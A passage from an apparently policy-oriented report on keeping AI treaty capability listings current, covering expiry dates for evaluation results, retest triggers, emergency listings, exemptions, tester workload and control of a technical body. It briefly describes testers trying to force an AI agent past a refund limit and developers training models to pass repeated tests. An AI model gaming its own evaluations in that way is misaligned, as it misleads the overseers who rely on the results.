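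An AI capability can stop being dangerous once defences improve, so the procedure for removing an entry should be at least as fast as the one for adding it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the drug conventions, removals can already be as fast as additions because they follow much the same steps, but governments have less reason to hurry. A company with a product to sell would have a strong interest in a removal, but it might struggle to find a government willing to propose it publicly.

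### Whether any existing route is fast enough

The table applies the growth formula from the Stockholm comparison to the faster routes. Each route's time runs from the proposal, or from the expert review for carfentanil, until the controls bind. The last column shows how many of the six AI models in the Boston biology trial's table of retirement dates stayed available to outside software for that long after release.

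| Route | Time | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Models still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 drug convention, as for carfentanil | about 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 6 of 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, no objection | 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 6 of 6 |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | about 14 months | 11 times | 4 times | 4 of 6 |
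| Chemical Weapons Convention, as for Novichok | about 20 months | 32 times | 7 times | 1 of 6 |
| SOLAS, tacit acceptance | about 24 months | 64 times | 11 times | 0 of 6 |
| Stockholm Convention, shortest path | 48 months | 4,096 times | 116 times | 0 of 6 |

Even six months is too long for some kinds of AI evidence, since models can saturate a new benchmark in less time and the leading model usually keeps its lead for only a few weeks. Under any procedure in the table, a ranking or a claim that no system has a particular ability would be out of date by the time the controls took effect.

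The speed of the procedure matters more for whether anyone can check the evidence. If a government proposed a listing as soon as a model came out and nobody objected, testers could probably repeat the original test on the same model until the controls became binding. After a dispute as long as the one over Novichok, most of the models would no longer be available. One objection could prevent the committee from checking a result, unless the treaty required companies to keep the models that a proposal relied on.

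Provisional control could be faster than anything in the table, because the controls would apply during the review. Testers would still need time to confirm the danger. The OPCW's report on Salisbury came 39 days after the attack, which is much longer than outside testers usually get with a new AI model. Over 39 days, an ability that doubles every four months grows by about a quarter, so the evidence would still be close to current when the controls began.

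That speed depends on a government making a proposal soon after the first sign of danger, and no treaty in the table sets a deadline for this. After Salisbury, the proposal took 226 days, even with a victim in hospital and a laboratory report that anyone could check. An AI company might be the only one to know that its model had a dangerous ability, and the procedure could not start until the company told a government.

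## Making the listing and its evidence rolling

A faster procedure makes the evidence behind a listing fresher when the controls begin, but the evidence keeps ageing after that. Under the older treaties, a listing usually stays in force until a government proposes a change, and nobody has to repeat any tests. Under a rolling procedure, someone must renew every listing, and every result behind it, by a set date.

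Making the listing and its evidence rolling requires a rule for how long a test result counts and a body that can apply it between conferences. Three papers from 2026 propose rules of this kind. Two draft AI treaties and the EU's AI Act give a standing body some of the necessary powers.

### Test results with expiry dates

Gilda and Gilda want every published score to carry a validity window, after which testers should evaluate the system again. The window's length depends on the strength of the evidence, which they sort into four tiers.

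| Type of evidence | Highest reliability it can have | Example of a validity window |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by an AI model or by crowd workers | 0.70 | weeks |
| Automatic scoring or a structured marking scheme | 0.85 | none given |
| Controlled study with people | 0.95 | months |
| Mathematical proof | 1.00 | indefinite |

A larger sample does not raise the maximum. When the window closes, the result's reliability drops to a low fixed value, so nobody should rely on the result until testers repeat it.

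Gilda and Gilda also object to averaging scores. A system that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy has an average of 0.79. They would rate it at 0.41, because fluent reasoning is worth little if the facts are wrong. A treaty dossier could follow the same rule. If a listing depends on evidence that a model can break into a network and evidence that it can hide there, the case is out of date as soon as either piece of evidence is out of date.

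They tried this rule on a public leaderboard of 54 models and ten kinds of task. None of the five models with the highest averages was among the five whose weakest scores were highest. That is a reason to be careful about averages, but it isn't evidence about expiry dates. They leave testing the validity windows to later work.

A treaty could not simply adopt these windows, because stronger evidence does not always stay valid longer. The Boston biology trial was a controlled study with people, so its window would last months, yet newer models had overtaken the ones it tested before the paper came out. An automatically scored test in which a model completed a simulated network attack would count as weaker evidence, but the finding that some AI system can do this will probably stay true for years. The window should depend on the claim as well as the method.

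*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme for organisations deciding whether to use an AI system. Each result goes into a register with an exact description of the tested system, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. The entry has an owner, a review date and sometimes a later expiry date. It also records how much the result depends on each component, so that a change to one component affects only the results that depend on it.

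| How much the result depends on the component | Effect of a patch | Effect of a minor update | Effect of a major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | review | retest | result invalid |
| Somewhat | none | review | retest |
| Slightly | none | none | review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If a result needs a retest, nobody may use it for new decisions, but it can support an existing permission until a set deadline.

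The worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A separate check on the company's server is meant to block refunds above a limit. Testers try 60 times to force one through, and none succeeds. This result depends critically on the model, so a major change to the model invalidates it and returns the claim to "unresolved". A drill that measures how fast staff notice a problem does not depend on the model, so its result remains valid.

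Srivastava's permissions cannot outlast the evidence they depend on, and an expired permission counts as no permission. The default maximum is 90 days for the most serious risks, 180 for the next level and 365 for the rest. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data.

Companies update AI models often, and under this system a run of small patches could make a model quite different from the one tested without any single patch triggering more than a review. Srivastava leaves it to each organisation to limit the total change. A fixed retest date would also catch this change, whatever the size of the updates.

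Nobody has tried the system on real decisions. The numbers in the refund example are made up, and the register's only software is a demonstration script. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, such as whether independent testers find failures that a company's own team misses. A record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.

Gilda and Gilda and Srivastava mostly set dates by the calendar. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, instead propose that the decision-maker choose a minimum level of confidence in advance and retest when confidence falls below it. The minimum is higher when a mistake would be more serious.

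They use "confidence" to mean how well the evidence supports a decision, which is different from how well the system performs. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout and records when doctors overrule it, while the other has only the accuracy figure. Only the hospital with the randomised rollout can defend its decision to use the model.

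To illustrate how confidence falls, they use exponential decay. If confidence halves over a fixed period, the time until a retest is:

months to retest = half-life in months × log₂(starting confidence ÷ minimum confidence)

Suppose confidence starts at 0.95 and has a half-life of 12 months. A retest is due after about three months if the minimum is 0.80, or about eight if it is 0.60. If the half-life is only four months, the 0.80 minimum requires a retest every month.

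The formula is hard to use because nobody has measured the half-life of dangerous-capability evidence. Srivastava and Sah also say that real decay often comes in jumps, for example when a competitor releases a new system. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not checked it against the results of real decisions.

Confidence eventually reaches zero in the formula, but in the accompanying text it falls only to the level it would have with no evidence, which makes more sense. A committee whose tests had all expired would return to whatever it assumed before the tests, rather than become certain that a capability was harmless. The parties therefore need to agree on that assumption when they write the treaty.

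### Who can change the list between conferences

Under the draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025, the Director-General of a technical body can immediately change the limits on training compute, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The United States and China are the Council's first members, and each has a veto.

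The technical body would also evaluate models that companies train within the limits and use the results to judge whether the limits need changing. MIRI wants it to watch for better ways to elicit capabilities from old models too. All parties would meet every three years to review the agreement, and MIRI thinks that interval may need to be shorter.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) relies instead on conferences held at least once a year. The draft bans AI systems that need more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and requires safeguards above 10²¹. The parties would use the conferences to review the ban's threshold as algorithms improve. They would also negotiate the creation of an agency that could adjust both thresholds itself.

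A yearly review is fast for a treaty, but a compute limit can become badly outdated in a year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a limit that was right at one conference is ten times too high by the next. At that rate, it falls by only about 17% over 30 days. Miotti's articles on reviewing the threshold contain no voting rule. If the conference could not agree, the old limit would presumably remain in force and cover less each year.

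The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by delegated act, a kind of law that it adopts itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission received this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

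The EU also has a rolling rule for evidence. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each covered model and keep it up to date. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is due within a month. They must also update it when something seriously undermines its conclusions, such as a major change to the model, a serious incident or a clear improvement in testing methods. The code therefore combines regular deadlines with triggers like those in Srivastava's register, although the companies write the reports themselves.

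Under the Stockholm Convention, exemptions need renewal but listings do not. An exemption, which lets a party keep using a listed chemical for a specific purpose, normally ends after five years. The conference can extend it by up to five years if the party submits a report explaining why it still needs the exemption. Once no party uses a particular exemption, it closes permanently.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How often | If nobody acts |
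|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, urgent changes to limits | Director-General, then the Executive Council | at any time | the change lapses after 30 days |
| Miotti's draft, compute threshold | conference, later perhaps an agency | at least once a year | not specified |
| EU AI Act, compute threshold | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | at any time | the threshold stays |
| EU code of practice, model reports | the company | every six months for its most capable models, and after major changes | the company breaks its commitment |
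| Stockholm Convention, exemption | conference | every five years at most | the exemption lapses |
| Stockholm Convention, listing | conference | no set interval | the listing stays |

### One cycle with numbers

Suppose a treaty lists the ability to carry out a network attack from start to finish without human help. Every 180 days, a standing technical body tests the best models it can get, then needs 30 days to check and publish the results.

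The body finishes a test on day 0, and the listing relies on the result from day 30. The next test ends on day 180, but its result comes out on day 210. Until then the listing still relies on the old one, so the age of the evidence just before its replacement is:

greatest age = days between tests + days to check the result

Here that is 210 days. With a test every 180 days, a 180-day validity window would leave the listing without valid evidence for 30 days in every cycle. A 270-day window covers the whole cycle and allows for a test that is 60 days late.

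The table shows how much a measure such as the time horizon would grow before the next result arrived.

| Days between tests | Greatest age of the evidence | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 120 days | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 180 | 210 days | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 365 | 395 days | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |

Over the shortest Stockholm listing process, the same measure would grow 4,096-fold at the faster rate. Even yearly testing would keep the evidence far closer to current models than listing an item once and never retesting it.

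The body would also have to decide which events force an early retest. By Epoch's count, a new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, so testing each one would mean about seven tests a year instead of two. The extra tests would be unnecessary for the listing, because a better model only strengthens the case that some system has the ability. The body would do better to reserve early retests for events that could weaken the case, such as the discovery of a fault in the test or a new defence that stops the attack.

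Exemptions need stricter triggers. Suppose a developer asks for an exemption on the grounds that its model cannot carry out the attack, and testers make 299 attempts that all fail. If the attempts are independent, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. The body grants an exemption for 180 days. On day 100 the developer releases a major update, which immediately invalidates the result under Srivastava's table. The developer would need 299 more failed attempts before the release, or about 2,995 if the treaty required a success rate below 0.1%.

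### When the evidence lapses

Day 270 may arrive without a new result for the listing, for example because the company with the best model has refused to give testers access or because two governments dispute the last test. The treaty needs a rule for whether the listing then stays in force or lapses.

If the listing lapses whenever a renewal fails, an opponent only has to cause a delay. Suppose each renewal has a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the danger. With a test every 180 days, the listing needs about ten renewals in five years, and its chance of surviving them all is 0.9^10, or 35%. With a test every 90 days, it needs about twenty, and the chance is 12%. More frequent tests would make the evidence fresher but the listing less likely to last. Even if each renewal had only a 2% chance of failing, the listing would survive five years of quarterly renewals about two times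 in three.

If the listing stands, delay no longer ends the controls, but the governments that want them have little reason to pay for another test, so the listing could outlast the danger. Developers would then want a retest, and a treaty could let them apply for one directly to the technical body. Under the AI Act, a company whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

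On balance, an approved listing should remain in force when its evidence lapses, but an exemption should end, because evidence of danger stays reliable longer than evidence of safety. The Stockholm Convention already makes this distinction. An AI treaty would need much shorter exemptions, and it would have to require test results where Stockholm requires a party to give reasons.

An emergency entry, by contrast, should lapse unless the parties confirm it, as MIRI's draft provides, because they have not voted on it. But 30 days is very short. The chemical weapons inspectors took 39 days to confirm the poison in Salisbury, so a 30-day emergency listing would have expired before their report. In MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could also end an emergency limit by withholding approval, even if the evidence had become stronger since the first day. A longer limit, such as 90 days,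 would leave time for a second team to repeat the test.

A developer can also lose an exemption because the technical body is late. The versions of MIRI's proposal treat a late reply in opposite ways. In *Article IV*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a planned training run in the monitored range counts as approved if the agency does not reply within 30 days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, though parties can appeal. In the November draft, such a run cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing.

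Automatic approval when the agency misses a deadline would reward companies for submitting requests when it was busiest, and blocking every request until the agency answers would let a slow or hostile agency stop legitimate work. Srivastava's treatment of results that await a retest is a better model for exemptions. If the body is late, the developer could keep offering the model as it is until a fixed deadline, but could not add new tools or release a more capable version on the old evidence. If the developer is late, the exemption would end.

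### Testers and access to models

A rolling system needs many more tests than a single listing, and outside testers are already short of time. Most of the extra work would come from exemptions. Suppose a treaty lists five capabilities, and 20 models are large enough to need testing. To keep the listings up to date, testers need one working example of each capability per cycle, or ten tests a year if they test every 180 days. To give all 20 models exemptions for all five capabilities, they must run 200 tests a year, plus more after every major update.

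If each test takes four people two weeks, the listings need about 80 person-weeks a year, or two full-time testers. The exemptions need 1,600 person-weeks, or about 35 full-time testers. This is feasible if the developers who want exemptions pay for the testing. Laboratory trials with volunteers would cost far more, so the body probably could not repeat them twice a year.

If the body still had too few testers, it could use Srivastava's method, which is to test the most serious risks first, keep some capacity for random checks, and give the governance committee a list of whatever remains untested. Under this method, a risk that nobody has monitored counts as unresolved. A treaty body would need the same rule, because otherwise a developer could present a missing test as a clean result.

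Access to models is difficult partly because companies and governments do not want rivals to examine their systems. In MIRI's draft, only the technical body's staff run the evaluations, in the body's facilities or in monitored data centres. Other governments may receive a summary of the results but not the model. This would help if the companies trusted the staff, but it would be hard to arrange for a model that its government considered a military secret.

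If exemptions lapse without new evidence, a developer that refuses to give testers access loses its exemption, so refusal brings no advantage. The listing itself depends less on any one company, because testers can use an open-weight model that has the ability, and no company can withdraw their copy.

### Duties that keep changing

Governments and companies need rules that stay the same long enough to follow. A rolling procedure would update the evidence every few months, but most retests would confirm the listing and leave duties unchanged. Changes to an entry could take effect on one of two fixed dates a year, with 90 days' notice, as CITES gives for its species lists.

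*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement that ends on a set date unless the parties vote to extend it. The rule is simple to check and has good precedents. But if developers expect the parties not to renew, they can spend the last months preparing to speed up. The vote also gives everyone with a stake in it a date to lobby towards. A separate expiry date for each exemption would avoid one large deadline, though companies would then lobby over each exemption.

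Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation, set up at the start, would work out the conditions under which developers could safely resume. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest-built large AI data centre took. With a longer notice period, a country outside the agreement might catch up before a member could respond. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods among the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

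### Control of the technical body

A body that decides every few months which models companies may release would attract pressure from several sides. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition lifts the limits, whether or not they have dealt with the underlying danger. Others might try to keep the limits after AI development had become safe.

Srivastava and Sah would divide the work as in financial auditing, with one group producing the evidence, another verifying it, and a third deciding. In a treaty, the developers and the technical body's testers could produce results, accredited laboratories from several countries could check them, and the conference or a council could rule on the outcome. This separation would make it harder for one company or government to control the whole process. But they do not cover manipulation of the evidence itself, which they call a serious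 gap.

One way to manipulate evidence is to repeat an easy test. Gilda and Gilda expect some teams to rerun a benchmark just to reset its expiry date, so they would keep a weak test in a weak tier however recent it is. That helps, but it would not stop a developer from training its model on similar tasks and then passing the same strong test every six months. To prevent this, the technical body would have to choose the tasks itself and change some of them in each cycle. It could run old and new tasks side by side to distinguish changes in the test from changes in the models.

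In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them. Since the Council acts by consensus, presumably neither the United States nor China could dismiss a Director-General alone, which protects the technical body from capture by one government. But either government could still veto any of the body's decisions, so a Director-General who wanted results would avoid proposals that either disliked.

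### States that never voted for the entry

The older treaties limit what a majority can impose on other states, and a rolling procedure would strain those limits more because changes would come more often. MIRI's draft goes furthest in letting some states bind others, since amendments take effect when the Executive Council agrees and the other parties can only recommend them. A country outside the Council could therefore be bound by a rule it had no vote on. To leave, it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large AI chip clusters. MIRI accepts that powerful countries will join only if the agreement serves their interests, and it leaves open who else might sit on the Council.

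EU governments have more protection. A qualified majority of them in the Council can block a change to the AI Act's threshold or withdraw the Commission's power to make such changes. They also share a parliament and a court, which the parties to an AI treaty would not.

A treaty could require a conference vote to list a new capability. For capabilities that every party had already accepted, the technical body could renew the evidence, replace outdated tests, and grant or end exemptions without a vote. Only an emergency listing could take effect before a vote, and it would lapse if no vote followed.

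However, the body could change which models an entry covers without amending its wording. If it replaced a hard hacking test with an easier one, many more models would count as having the listed ability, and some countries might find their companies under unexpected controls. A harder test would release models from control. To guard against this, the treaty could require the body to publish how many models each new test would add or remove, and let a third of the parties send any large change to the conference.
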